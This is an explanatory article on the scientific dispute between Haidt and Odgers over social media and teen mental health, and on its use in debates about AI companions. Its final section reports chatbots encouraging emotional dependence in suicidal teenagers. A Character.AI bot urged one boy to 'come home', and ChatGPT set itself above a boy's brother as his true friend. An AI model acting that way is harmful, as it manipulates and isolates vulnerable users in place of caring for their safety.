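# The Haidt–Odgers dispute over smartphones and teen mental health, and its use in debates about AI harm

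## What Haidt claims and what his critics reply

The Haidt–Odgers dispute is a disagreement among psychologists over whether smartphones and social media caused the rise in depression, anxiety and self-harm among teenagers that began in the early 2010s. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, says they did. Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, says the research does not show this. People now also cite the dispute when arguing about AI companions, which are chatbots used as friends, partners or confidants. Some cite it to warn about these products, and others to call the warnings a moral panic, meaning public alarm greater than the evidence supports.

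Haidt published *The Anxious Generation* in March 2024. Odgers reviewed it in the journal Nature days later, on 29 March. In *The great rewiring* (2024), she predicted that the book would sell a lot of copies and wrote that its main claim "is not supported by science". Haidt answered on 9 April with *Yes, Social Media Really Is a Cause of the Epidemic of Teenage Mental Illness* (2024). He granted that adults had raised alarms over novels, bicycles, comic books and video games, and that the sceptics had been right more often than not, but he thought they were wrong this time. The two met for a public discussion at the University of Virginia on 8 October 2024.

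### Haidt's case

Haidt's account begins in the 1980s, when American parents who feared crime and abduction started keeping their children indoors or under supervision. Children lost the free play and small risks through which, he argues, young mammals learn to manage fear. Smartphones then took the place of that play. In *End the Phone-Based Childhood Now* (2024), an essay adapted from the book, Haidt dates the change from a "play-based" to a "phone-based" childhood to between 2010 and 2015. The share of American teenagers with a smartphone rose from 23 percent in 2011 to 73 percent in 2015.

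Teen mental health worsened in roughly the same years. American rates of depression and anxiety were fairly stable in the 2000s, then rose by more than half in many studies between 2010 and 2019. The suicide rate rose 48 percent among people aged 10 to 19, and 131 percent among girls aged 10 to 14. Haidt sees similar patterns in Canada, Britain, Australia, New Zealand and the Nordic countries, and his argument relies heavily on the number of countries affected. He accepts that the 2008 financial crisis, school shootings, academic pressure or opioids may have contributed in some places, but says none of them fits both the timing and the number of countries.

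Timing alone would prove little, so Haidt also proposes four mechanisms, which he calls "foundational harms": lost time with friends, lost sleep, fragmented attention and addiction. Most of them depend on how many hours teenagers spend on screens. In a book excerpt published by The Free Press, Haidt puts leisure screen time for 13-to-18-year-olds at close to 50 hours a week and asks what those hours replaced. The time Americans aged 15 to 24 spent with friends outside school fell from about two hours a day to 67 minutes by 2019. Sleep also declined in the early 2010s. The typical adolescent receives 237 notifications a day, according to one study that Haidt cites. By his reading of the surveys, between 5 and 15 percent of adolescents use social media or games compulsively, in a way that disrupts the rest of their lives, but he adds that most teenagers do not become addicted.

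Haidt partly accepts the objection that teenagers lost nothing by moving their friendships online, especially for isolated young people. But face-to-face contact involves bodies and facial expressions, happens in real time, and mostly joins two or a few people. It also takes place in communities that are hard to leave, which gives everyone a reason to repair quarrels. Haidt thinks online contact weakens all of these features, and that the loss matters most in early puberty, when experience shapes the brain most strongly.

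Haidt's theory differs from a complaint about screen time because it describes a collective trap, in which each teenager stays on a platform because the others are there, though many would prefer that nobody were. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked more than 1,000 college students how much money they would want for deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The average answers were $59 and $47. When the researchers asked students to assume that most others at their school would quit too, the average fell below zero, meaning that students would, on average, pay for this to happen. The study measured college students' preferences, not the mental health of 13-year-olds, but it does show that heavy use is poor evidence that users are content.

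Haidt also uses the trap to answer critics who stress that the correlations are small. A girl who stays off Instagram still suffers if her classmates no longer meet after school. Comparing her with a classmate who uses it then understates the damage, because both girls have lost something. Haidt and his New York University colleague Zachary Rausch make this argument at length in *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026), where they suggest that group effects could turn out much larger than anything a study of individuals picks up. If so, studies of individuals cannot establish the size of the effect, and the case for a large one has to rest on evidence about whole communities or countries.

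If the problem is collective, one family can do little about it alone, and Haidt's remedies are accordingly norms for whole communities. The Anxious Generation, the campaign that grew out of the book, lists four:

- no smartphones before high school (around age 14), with basic phones until then;
- no social media before 16;
- phone-free schools, from the first bell to the last;
- more independence, free play and responsibility in the real world.

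Haidt warns against skipping the fourth norm, since children who lose their devices and gain nothing in exchange will feel deprived. He also makes a testable prediction that any community that adopts all four norms will see substantial improvement in youth mental health within two years.

### Odgers's case

Odgers has studied adolescent mental health for more than two decades. Her first objection is that hundreds of researchers, herself included, have already searched for the large effects Haidt describes and found "a mix of no, small and mixed associations". Most of the data are correlational. An analysis across 72 countries found no consistent link between wellbeing and the spread of social media, and the largest long-term American study of adolescent brain development found no drastic changes associated with digital technology. The brain study is especially relevant because Haidt writes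 of a "great rewiring" of childhood and of children's brains.

Her second objection is reverse causation: distress may lead to heavier use of a technology rather than result from it. Odgers argues that studies following the same teenagers over time suggest that those who already have mental-health problems use the platforms more, or use them differently. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cited do not support the claim that influence runs only from distress to use. They accept that it sometimes runs that way, but maintain that, among adolescents, the evidence is stronger that use leads to depression.

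Odgers offers several explanations for the rise other than phones. At Virginia she began with measurement. According to Carr and Somers, who wrote up the discussion for the university, she argued that the Affordable Care Act made annual screening for depression and anxiety routine, that psychiatrists' diagnostic manual changed its definitions, and that young people became more willing to talk about their troubles. These changes would raise the number of recorded cases but would not readily raise the number of suicides, and Odgers herself cites rising suicide among girls as a sign of crisis.

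Odgers looks to adults' problems to explain the part of the rise that is real. In her review, she pointed to economic hardship in the poorest families, which the psychologist Jean Twenge disputed within days on After Babel, Haidt's newsletter. In an April 2026 TED talk, Odgers put more weight on parents, saying that caregivers' mental health is "by far the strongest predictor" of children's mental health, according to UC Irvine's *Stop blaming the phone*. Between 1999 and 2020, 1.2 million American children lost a parent to drugs or firearms, and the rate of parental loss to overdose doubled between 2011 and 2021. These losses coincide with the decline in teenagers' mental health about as closely as the spread of smartphones does. A strong predictor of which children fall ill doesn't necessarily explain why more of them do than before, but Odgers can answer this objection because she also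 holds that adults' mental health has deteriorated.

Haidt replies that overdoses and the Affordable Care Act are American, but the trouble appeared across the Western world at about the same time. Odgers disputes this. *Jonathan Haidt's Claims On Kids & Tech Crumble Under Scrutiny* (2024), a Techdirt article by Mike Masnick that openly sides with her, transcribes her answer at Virginia. She cited a 2023 paper in The Lancet and described a general trend of declining rates across European countries, Canada and Australia, with great variation between them. Haidt, on the same stage, spoke of large increases in suicide in many Scandinavian countries. A simultaneous rise in many countries would rule out American causes as the main explanation. If the pattern is patchy and depends on the measure and the years chosen, Haidt loses his best argument against rival explanations.

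Odgers's remaining objection is that Haidt is directing limited money and attention at the wrong target. She told the TED audience that American middle and high schools have one counsellor for every 500 students, and that spending millions on pouches to lock up phones will not change that. She would tax large technology companies to pay for counsellors, teachers, parks, drop-in centres and digital mental-health services. She thinks teenagers can easily evade bans, and that bans are unfair to those who go online for support they lack at home, including many from marginalised groups. But in her review she also called for "considerable reforms" to the platforms and described many of Haidt's proposals as reasonable, and at Virginia the two agreed on phone-free schools.

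### Other critics, other objections

According to Center for Scholars & Storytellers' *Understanding the Data*, Bethany Teachman, the psychologist who moderated the Virginia discussion, said that most researchers in the field have reached conclusions similar to Odgers's. But the critics don't all make the same objection. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, doubts that the crisis is specific to young people. He told Platformer's *Inside the debate over The Anxious Generation* that the mental health of older American adults is far worse, and that middle-aged white men are several times more likely than teenage girls to kill themselves. However, Ferguson is comparing rates at one time, while Haidt's claim is about change over time, and the rate among girls can start low and still more than double.

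Andrew Przybylski of the Oxford Internet Institute mainly objects that Haidt lacks the evidence his claims require. "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence," he said of the book, in a remark that Fortune repeated. He objects to weak research and to the way advocates and official bodies turn it into policy. Someone could share these objections and still suspect that Haidt will eventually prove right.

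Amy Orben, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, is a leading sceptic, but she has found that the link between social media use and poor wellbeing varies with age. A large British study that she led in 2022, with Przybylski among her co-authors, found that the link was stronger at ages 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. The average over all teenagers can therefore be small even if some of them, at some ages, fare a good deal worse. Haidt and Rausch use this finding to argue for a minimum age of 16, one of Haidt's four norms, and they recommend a later evidence review led by Orben to their readers.

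### Two questions

Some of the disagreement comes from people answering two different questions, which Haidt and Rausch now separate. Their "product safety question" is whether ordinary use of a platform is reasonably safe for a young user. Their "historical trends question" is whether the spread of smartphones and social media was a major cause of the rise in teenage mental illness from the early 2010s. They concede that the second question is harder, because surveys and experiments run today cannot settle what happened more than a decade ago.

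Alcohol shows that a product can be unsafe for teenagers without explaining why their mental health got worse. Nobody thinks alcohol is safe for 13-year-olds, but as Odgers points out, drinking among American teenagers has fallen to record lows, so it can hardly explain the decline in their mental health.

When the historical question is separated from the product safety question, Haidt and Odgers are closer than their exchanges suggest. Haidt and Rausch count sextortion (blackmail with sexual images), cyberbullying and contact with predators as direct harms of social media, and they know of no researcher who denies that millions of adolescents suffer them every year. Odgers wrote in her review that it can be true both that social media is not driving an epidemic of mental illness and that the platforms need considerable reform. On product safety, they still disagree about whether hours of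 ordinary scrolling make teenagers depressed, and reverse causation matters as much there as it does for the historical question.

Critics of each side have noticed that the argument shifts between social media's effects on mental health and its direct harms, such as sextortion. Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam* criticized Odgers's TED talk for focusing on whether social media predicts depression and leaving out serious discussion of the direct harms. Techdirt had earlier criticized Haidt for answering questions about mental health at Virginia by talking about sextortion.

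Haidt and Rausch do try to connect the two questions. They estimate that direct harms reach more than ten million American adolescents a year, and argue that harm on this scale makes it plausible that social media changed the national figures. The estimate supports this inference less than it seems to, because it has no 2009 baseline for comparison and some of the harassment that now happens on phones would once have happened in person. Haidt and Rausch say that their evidence on safety does not prove the historical claim.

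They also state their evidence threshold, meaning how strong the evidence of harm must be before anyone restricts a product. They ask readers to apply the standard of a civil trial, in which the side more likely to be right wins. They argue that a mistaken restriction would do little harm, since children would merely wait until 16 for an account, while wrongly leaving the product unrestricted would leave millions exposed to harm. Odgers would reject the claim that a mistaken restriction does little harm, because in her view it cuts some teenagers off from support and draws money away from remedies that would help.

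### The World Happiness Report 2026

*World Happiness Report 2026*, published in March 2026, presented both sides of the dispute. Its editors invited Haidt and Rausch to set out their case, then issued a call for papers offering other perspectives. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) conclude in the report that heavy social media use is an important part of the explanation for falling youth wellbeing in English-speaking countries and Western Europe, but certainly not all of it. Their summary also notes that young people use social media in much the same way everywhere, yet their wellbeing has fallen, both absolutely and relative to adults, only in those two regions. This pattern makes it harder to argue that social media played a larger role.

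In the chapter directly after Haidt and Rausch's, *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) examined how three American bodies turned research on social media into advice in 2023 and 2024. They did not try to refute Haidt and Rausch. The Surgeon General's office urged policies to limit children's access. The American Psychological Association concluded that social media is not inherently good or bad for young people and recommended design changes. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found that the research "did not support the conclusion" that social media changes adolescent health at the population level, and cautioned against sweeping restrictions.

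Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski found that the three reports drew on similar kinds of research, at least in methods, topics and age groups, but cited few of the same studies. Of the 617 journal articles cited across the reports, four (less than 1 percent) appeared in all three, and another 20 appeared in two. The percentage is a little misleading, because the National Academies cited 527 articles and the Surgeon General only 64. Even if all 64 had appeared in the other two reports, the overlap would have been only about 10 percent. Still, only four of those 64 did.

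Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski attribute the divergence largely to how each body summarised and presented its material. In one of their examples, the American Psychological Association supported a claim about the dangers of infinite scroll with a study of self-control among Mexican-American teenagers that did not cover social media. Only about 17 percent of the cited articles on social media used methods that could plausibly show causation.

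Part of the disagreement, though, is simply that the National Academies and the Surgeon General asked different questions. The National Academies asked whether the research showed that social media had changed adolescent health across the population, while the Surgeon General asked whether it showed that the platforms were sufficiently safe for children. Both answered no, and those answers are compatible. Either kind of proof was unlikely to be found in a field where so few studies can establish cause.

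## The evidence that social media harms teenagers' mental health

### How strong is the link?

Both sides accept that teenagers who use social media heavily are more often depressed or anxious than light users, but they disagree about how much this matters.

In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Orben and Przybylski found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in teenagers' wellbeing, which is the sceptics' best-known number. They analysed three large surveys of British and American teenagers, with more than 350,000 participants in total. The results of such an analysis depend on which survey questions researchers use to measure wellbeing and technology use, and on what else they adjust for. Orben and Przybylski therefore ran a specification curve, an analysis that runs every defensible version of a statistical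 test and reports the full range of results.

In the same year, Yvonne Kelly and colleagues published a far more alarming figure, which Haidt and Rausch cite in After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* (2026). Kelly's team studied 10,904 children aged 14 in the UK Millennium Cohort Study, one of the three surveys Orben and Przybylski used. Depression was about twice as common among those who used social media for at least five hours a day as among those who used it for less than an hour. Among girls, the risk was 2.65 times as high.

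Heavy social media users can have twice the depression risk of other teenagers even if heavy use explains only a tiny share of the variation in who is depressed. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 teenagers, 100 are heavy users. Ten of them are depressed (10 percent), as are 45 of the other 900 (5 percent). The heavy users have twice the risk, but heavy use explains only about 0.4 percent of the variation. Most heavy users are not depressed, and most of the depressed teenagers are not heavy users, so knowing how much a teenager uses social media helps little in predicting whether they are depressed. If heavy use caused the whole difference in risk, it would account for five of the 55 cases.

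Haidt and Rausch also accuse the sceptics of "blending" different technologies (email with social media), outcomes (general wellbeing with anxiety) and groups (adults with teenage girls) in their averages. They argue that this dilutes any link between heavy social media use and depression in girls. Some critics still rely on broad measures. The libertarian magazine Reason (2026), for example, argued against age bans by citing an Oxford study of nearly 12,000 children that found no correlation between mental wellbeing and screen time of all kinds.

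Helliwell and colleagues report that among 15-year-olds in 47 countries, life satisfaction was higher among those who used the internet for communication, news or learning, and lower among those who used it for social media, gaming or browsing for fun. Averaging these activities together would hide both patterns. The association with social media use also varied by sex and region. In Western Europe, girls who used social media for more than seven hours a day rated their lives almost one point lower, out of ten, than girls who used it for less than an hour. For boys outside Western Europe, the gap was essentially zero.

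When researchers separate the data by technology, outcome and group, they can choose which combination to examine, and will find a strong link somewhere by chance. Haidt and Rausch have a decent answer, because their theory is specifically about girls who use social media heavily, and the link appears for those girls in separate datasets.

Wellbeing may also not fall steadily as social media use rises. A study of 100,000 adolescents found the best wellbeing among moderate users and poorer wellbeing among both non-users and the heaviest users. EFF, a digital-rights group, quotes this study and says that research has "consistently disproven" the assumed connection between social media and poor mental health, but the study is hardly evidence against the claim that heavy users do worse. It may be evidence against total abstinence, though reverse causation could again explain the result for non-users,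 since isolated teenagers have less reason to open an account.

### Which comes first?

Longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, can show whether heavy use tends to come before or after distress. Odgers relies on three publications, by Puukko, Heffer and Hancock and their colleagues. After Babel's *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression* cites work by Riehm and colleagues, Nagata and colleagues, and Grund and Luciana against them. The last two used the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) cohort, which has followed more than 10,000 American children since they were nine or ten. Odgers had cited research on the same cohort that found no drastic changes in children's brains.

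| Study | Participants | Does distress predict later use? | Does use predict later distress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puukko 2020 | 2,891 Finnish adolescents over six years | Yes, slightly | No |
| Heffer 2019 | 597 Canadian pupils over one year | Girls yes, boys no | Girls no, boys borderline |
| Hancock 2022 | 24 longitudinal studies combined | No | No |
| Riehm 2019 | 6,595 Americans aged 12–15 | No test | Yes |
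| Nagata 2025 | ABCD cohort | No | Yes |
| Grund and Luciana 2025 | ABCD cohort | No | No test |

Part of the conflict comes from measurement. Puukko's team asked how often teenagers chatted, posted and followed friends, not how many hours they spent, so someone who scrolled silently all evening would score low. Hancock's team pooled depression with anxiety and loneliness, and adults with teenagers, and found no link in either direction. That result supports neither Haidt's position nor Odgers's claim that distress comes first.

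Heffer's study is Odgers's best evidence, although only for girls. *After Babel* points out that among boys, the estimated effect of social media use on later depression only just missed statistical significance and was slightly larger than the estimated effect of depression on later use among girls. It also notes that use in the first year correlated with depression in the second for both sexes. That correlation is weak evidence that use causes depression, because a girl who was already depressed in the first year would probably still be depressed in the second, whatever she did online.

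Riehm's team tried to account for the possibility that poor mental health leads teenagers to use social media more. They adjusted for mental health at the start, then measured social media use a year later and distress a year after that. Teenagers who used social media for more than three hours a day had a 60 percent higher risk of depression and anxiety problems than non-users. However, a teenager whose mental health got worse between the first and second surveys could still have started using social media more as a result.

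Nagata's team compared each child with that child's own usual level, which removes stable differences such as temperament or family background. When children's use rose above their usual level, their depressive symptoms a year later were 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation of extra use. A rise in symptoms did not predict more use. After Babel calls this effect medium-sized by the standards of such models, but a sceptic can fairly call it small.

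Grund and Luciana found that anxious and depressed nine-year-olds did not go on to use more social media as teenagers. After Babel counts their paper among those showing that social media use leads to depression, but describes them as testing only whether depression leads to use. Grund and Luciana also found that impulsive children and those with behaviour problems later used more social media. Such children may be more likely to become depressed anyway.

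The newer American studies weaken Odgers's suggestion that the link runs only from distress to use, but they do not prove that use causes depression. A divorce or bullying at school could raise screen time one year and symptoms the next, and After Babel acknowledges that none of the six studies checked the assumptions needed to infer a cause from a prediction.

### What happens when people cut back?

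Randomised experiments can provide better evidence. Researchers randomly assign people either to cut down on social media or to carry on as usual, then compare the two groups. They usually report an effect size (g), which is the difference between the groups' averages measured in standard deviations. An effect size of 0.2 is conventionally considered small.

In *The effects of social media restriction*, Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025) combined 32 trials of restricting social media use, with 5,544 participants whose average age was 23. Cutting back improved wellbeing (g = 0.17, 95% CI 0.08 to 0.27), which they concluded was "only weak support" for restricting use. Haidt and Rausch cite the same analysis as evidence of "substantial declines" in symptoms.

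A preprint from June 2026, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, gives slightly larger figures of 0.22 for depression and 0.19 for anxiety, based on 35 studies and 7,160 people. It also estimates that a short-term worldwide reduction in use could relieve about 17 percent of cases of depressive symptoms. But most participants were of college age and most trials lasted one to three weeks, so they are weak evidence for a worldwide estimate.

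In 2024, Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments, found an average effect indistinguishable from zero, and wrote that this undermined Haidt's causal claims. Shores of Academia's *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments* objects that Ferguson mixed trials measuring depression with trials measuring only how satisfied people felt that day, and long trials with very short ones. By Ferguson's own figures, people who gave up social media for a single day felt worse (−0.18), possibly because of withdrawal, while a week made almost no difference (0.02) and several weeks helped (0.20).

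The blog also alleges errors in the data. Ferguson recorded one experiment, by Andrew Lepp and colleagues, as the strongest evidence that cutting back does harm. The blog says the result pointed the other way, and Lepp agreed. Ferguson replied that he was comfortable with his interpretation.

Splitting up studies after seeing their results can produce patterns that are not real, and only three of these trials lasted a single day. Burnell and colleagues found no consistent difference by trial length. But the 2026 preprint, using a comparison planned in advance, found that longer trials had larger effects on depression. The most reasonable reading is that a few weeks of cutting back improves young adults' mental health, with an average effect size of about 0.2. Ferguson's estimate of zero is probably due in good part to the data included in it.

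Even 0.2 may be too high, because participants know that they are cutting back and may expect to feel better. It may also be too low, because many of them barely cut back. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four new experiments by Abigail Bradley, Andrea Howard and colleagues at Carleton University, with more than 870 young adults. Caps of 30 or 60 minutes a day did not improve mental health. But in the first three experiments, participants who had been averaging nearly three hours a day cut only about 12 to 29 minutes, according to their phones' records. The experiments are good evidence that telling people to use social media less does not improve their mental health, but weaker evidence about whether actually using it less would.

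Meta ran its own experiment in 2020, code-named Project Mercury. According to court filings described in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, 2025), people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filings, written by lawyers for American school districts that are suing Meta, quote a staff researcher saying the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Meta ended the research without publishing it, and says it stopped because the method was flawed. The underlying documents are not public, so outsiders cannot judge the method or the size of the effect. As described, the result is consistent with many published trials, but it is better evidence of what Meta knew than of how much harm its products do.

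None of this directly concerns 13-year-olds. Monika Neff Lind, Odgers and colleagues make that their main point in *We don’t know how social media bans will affect youth* (2026). They reviewed the restriction experiments and found none with participants under 16. Their finding is nearly right, but the preprint *Innovations in Practice* describes a pilot trial of a 21-day break from smartphones and social media with 82 British pupils aged 13 to 18.

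Lind's team also stressed that 40 percent of the experiments found that cutting back had no effect or did harm. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the trials in Burnell's analysis averaged about 170 people, and a trial of that size would usually miss a real effect of 0.17.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *A study claims that social media bans for teenagers lack evidence* (2026), the lawyer Paloma Llaneza criticised the paper for its authors' interests, noting that Odgers sits on a YouTube advisory committee on youth and families and that two co-authors have ties to digital mental-health companies. The authors had declared these ties. Llaneza's stronger criticism was that they dismissed adult trials as irrelevant to bans, then used the same trials to argue that restriction has little effect. José César Perales, a psychologist at the University of Granada, thought the review methodologically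 weak but agreed that trials of adults provide little evidence about adolescents.

### What an effect of 0.17 would mean

If Burnell's figure is right, few individuals would notice the effect of cutting back. A person chosen at random from the group that cut back would be doing better than one chosen at random from the group that did not about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if cutting back had no effect.

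Across a population, the same effect looks bigger. Suppose that 15 percent of teenagers score above the clinical cut-off for depression, and social media worsens everyone's score by 0.17 standard deviations. Because many teenagers were just below the cut-off, the share above it rises to about 19 percent, which is roughly 40 more pupils in a school of 1,000.

The calculation assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Real symptom scores are usually lopsided, so 19 percent is approximate, but this does not affect the dispute. The calculation also assumes that everyone's score moves by the same amount, which some critics would reject. *Banning children's social media use*, an article opposing bans, cites research finding that the amount of use has no effect on wellbeing for a great majority of children. If so, an average of 0.17 would reflect a larger effect on a minority,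 and the number of new cases would depend on how close those children already were to the cut-off.

The most important assumption is that a short-term effect in adults who cut back on social media carries over to teenagers who have used it for years. Lind and colleagues reject this assumption, as do Haidt and Rausch, who expect the true effect to be larger because of the collective trap.

Orben, often Haidt's opponent, has partly accepted this criticism of the trials. She, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues argue in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) that stopping something need not undo the effects of having started it. People who quit a language app for a week stay about as fluent as before, but that does not mean the app taught them nothing. Smokers who quit become irritable in the first fortnight, so a short trial might make cigarettes look beneficial.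 Short trials may therefore understate the harm from years of use. The same reasoning casts doubt on Haidt's prediction that mental health will improve within two years of a community adopting his norms, since damage that does not reverse in weeks may not reverse in two years either.

### Broadband, Facebook and whole countries

Natural experiments, in which circumstances rather than researchers decide who gets a technology first, can show effects on whole communities over several years. Fast internet, which made photos and videos on social media much easier to use, reached some regions before others. After Babel reports that in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States, mental health worsened as broadband spread, especially among young women and girls. The reported effects included more hospital diagnoses of mental disorders and higher suicide rates.

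One chapter of the World Happiness Report applied a similar method to 30 European countries between 2016 and 2024, using differences in local internet speed. Helliwell and colleagues summarise it as finding that internet use strongly reduced wellbeing among Generation Z, had almost no effect on middle-aged people, and slightly increased wellbeing among baby boomers. It did more harm where more of a person's peers used social media, as Haidt's collective trap would predict.

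The weakness of all these studies is that broadband also brings games, pornography, streaming and news, which makes it a blend by the standard Haidt and Rausch apply to their critics. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) avoided this problem by using Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges, and found that students' mental health worsened after they got access. But those were college students in the mid-2000s, when Facebook was very different from TikTok today.

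The main opposing evidence is the 72-country analysis that Odgers cited in her review. Matti Vuorre and Przybylski compared the spread of Facebook with national wellbeing from 2008 to 2019 and found no sign of widespread psychological harm. This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that social media harms young people everywhere. It is more compatible with regional harm, because youth wellbeing has fallen only in Western Europe and a group of English-speaking countries, and a global analysis can miss a regional effect. Vuorre and Przybylski also measured wellbeing rather than depression, and did not examine young teenagers separately.

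If the harm is regional, though, Haidt needs to explain why. Helliwell and colleagues found that the link between social media use and low wellbeing is stronger in those regions, but not by enough to explain the large falls in wellbeing there. They also found that for girls in Britain and Ireland, a strong sense of belonging at school made about four times as much difference to life satisfaction as using social media a little rather than a lot.

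### What would settle it

The most useful missing evidence is a large experiment in which young teenagers cut back together with their friends. Orben is running one in Bradford, in northern England, with the epidemiologist Dan Lewer. The team aims to recruit 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15 from 10 to 12 schools, according to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026). The researchers assign whole year groups at random, so that most of a pupil's classmates face the same rules. In one group, an app limits social media to an hour a day and blocks it from 9pm to 7am. In the control group, the app only records use. After six weeks, the researchers will compare the groups' anxiety, which is the main outcome, as well as their depression and wellbeing.

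The design deals with several faults of earlier trials. The participants are the right age, the app enforces the limit, and classmates cut back at the same time. But six weeks is short, and pupils can see that an app is restricting them. According to the registry, enrolment is scheduled from 7 September 2026 to 31 March 2027 and completion by 31 May 2027, so there are no results yet.

The British government has said it will ban social media for under-16s by spring 2027. If the ban arrives before the last schools finish, pupils in the control group could lose access too. The ban will also create a much larger natural experiment. Wellcome, a health research charity, is spending £9.3 million on ten studies covering more than 300,000 young people, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Under-16 Social Media Ban* (2026). Sebastian, in *We must study how the social media ban impacts youth mental health*,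 says the teams will measure young people's mental health before the ban and follow them for at least a year after it. Because a nationwide ban leaves no unaffected group of the same age in the country, some teams will compare them with young people just over 16 or in countries without a ban.

A clear improvement in Bradford would weaken the claim that we can learn nothing about teenagers from effects in adults. If the app cuts use sharply and anxiety does not change, Haidt could still argue that six weeks was too short. He would find it much harder to explain a year of the ban with high compliance and no improvement. Either result would help answer the product safety question much more than the historical trends question.

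## How the dispute is used to warn about AI companions and to dismiss the warnings

People are already arguing about AI companions without these results. By October 2026 the comparison with social media was familiar enough for the headline of a wire story, ABC News' *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (2026), to include the question of whether AI safety would be different. Some people conclude from the social media dispute that society acted too late, and others conclude that it panicked. A third group thinks the research was too poor to guide anyone and wants AI research to be better.

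### "We missed the window"

In After Babel's *Don’t Give Your Child Any AI Companions*, written before the 2025 holidays, Haidt says that adults "missed the window to act early" on social media because they were in awe of it. He expects scientists to need decades to agree about chatbots too, so he would presume that any new technology that radically alters childhood is "harmful until demonstrated to be safe". He asks readers whether they would send their children off to play with friendly-seeming aliens who landed on Earth. He advises parents not to buy any AI companions or AI toys. Brookings' summary of his October 2026 podcast interview, *Parenting in an AI revolution* (2026), says that he sees AI as the largest disrupter of childhood yet.

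This standard requires much less evidence of harm than the civil-trial standard Haidt and Rausch proposed for social media, because a product fails until someone shows that it is safe.

Gaia Bernstein, a law professor at Seton Hall, argued for early restrictions on AI companions in *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media* (August 2025). She wrote that restrictions would meet less resistance because companies' business models were still changing and children were less invested in companions than in social media or games. She accepts that early action might block benefits nobody knows about yet. Her brief for Brookings, *From Bans to Recalls* (2026), describes three layers of harm: chatbots that lack guardrails, designs that use flattery and human-like personas to create dependence, and the loss of the awkward, sometimes painful contact with other people through which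 children learn social skills.

Haidt's warning opens with a claim about historical trends that his critics dispute, that social media drove up youth mental illness. Anyone who rejects that claim has less reason to presume that the next technology will do the same. They could still think that platforms exposed millions of teenagers to sextortion and cyberbullying before anyone acted, and want chatbots scrutinized earlier for that reason alone.

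Haidt is also inconsistent about how much he knows. He writes that "we can be confident" chatbots will replace children's human relationships rather than add to them. But he and Rausch say in the introduction to another After Babel essay that nobody yet knows how companions will shape emotional development, which is closer to the evidence.

### "Yet another moral panic"

Freethink's *A tragedy, a lawsuit, and the birth of an AI moral panic*, from late 2025, takes the opposite view, using Garcia v. Character Technologies. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, killed himself in 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a Character.AI chatbot based on a Game of Thrones character. His mother sued, alleging that the chatbot instigated his death.

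Freethink compares her suit with earlier ones in which families blamed songs by Ozzy Osbourne and Judas Priest, the video game EverQuest and the Netflix series 13 Reasons Why for young people's suicides. Such suits generally failed because courts treated the works as protected speech and the families struggled to show that a song or a show had caused a death. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a chatbot, unlike a song, generates its replies in response to what a particular boy has just written. The judge in Garcia also refused to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, saying she was not prepared to hold that a language model's output is speech.

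Much of Freethink's argument depends on how to read the chat log. When Setzer promised to come home to the chatbot, it urged him to do so as soon as possible. The Bennett School (2025) at Cambridge quotes this as a tragic example of where attachment to a companion can lead. Freethink thinks the model may have treated "home" as a place in the fantasy, and points out that when Setzer had raised suicide earlier, the chatbot pleaded with him not to consider it. Both readings fit the words, but Freethink's argument is about what the chatbot meant, and a product can endanger a suicidal teenager without meaning anything. The article concedes that the chatbot failed to alert anyone, which a lawyer might argue was negligent. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the suit in January 2026, so no jury decided between the readings.

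Other chat logs are harder to explain as misunderstood role play. In Brookings' May 2026 webinar *AI Companion Bots as a Public Health Issue*, Bernstein read from the ChatGPT conversations of Adam Raine, whose parents sued OpenAI after his death. Raine had written that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother. ChatGPT replied that his brother knew only what Raine let him see, whereas it had seen everything and was "still here, still listening, still your friend".

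Freethink also states flatly that social media does not lead to poor mental health in young people. That goes too far, because young adults who cut back for a few weeks feel slightly better on average. Freethink is more careful about AI. It accepts that chatbots may cause real problems for some young people, says the research is too new to tell, and asks everyone to decide in advance what evidence would change their minds.

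Some people who warn of a panic also want regulation. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) tells policymakers to avoid "moral panic about chatbots and AI" but supports targeted safeguards against documented harms. Ambrose objects to copying age verification and blanket bans from social media laws. Ambrose's think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, had already argued in *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) that a ban would cut young people off from support available at any hour. Odgers makes much the same argument against social media bans.

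Odgers does not necessarily dismiss fears about chatbots. Between November 2023 and May 2024, she and Gillian Hayes led a national survey of AI use among 1,510 Americans aged 9 to 17. When UC Irvine (2025) announced the results, Odgers said, "Everyone is scrambling to understand how our children may be impacted." Forty-five percent had used ChatGPT or something similar in the past month, but only 7 percent used generative AI daily, and virtual friends were far less common. Fewer than 6 percent reported negative social or academic effects. The National Science Foundation and a gift from Microsoft funded the work.

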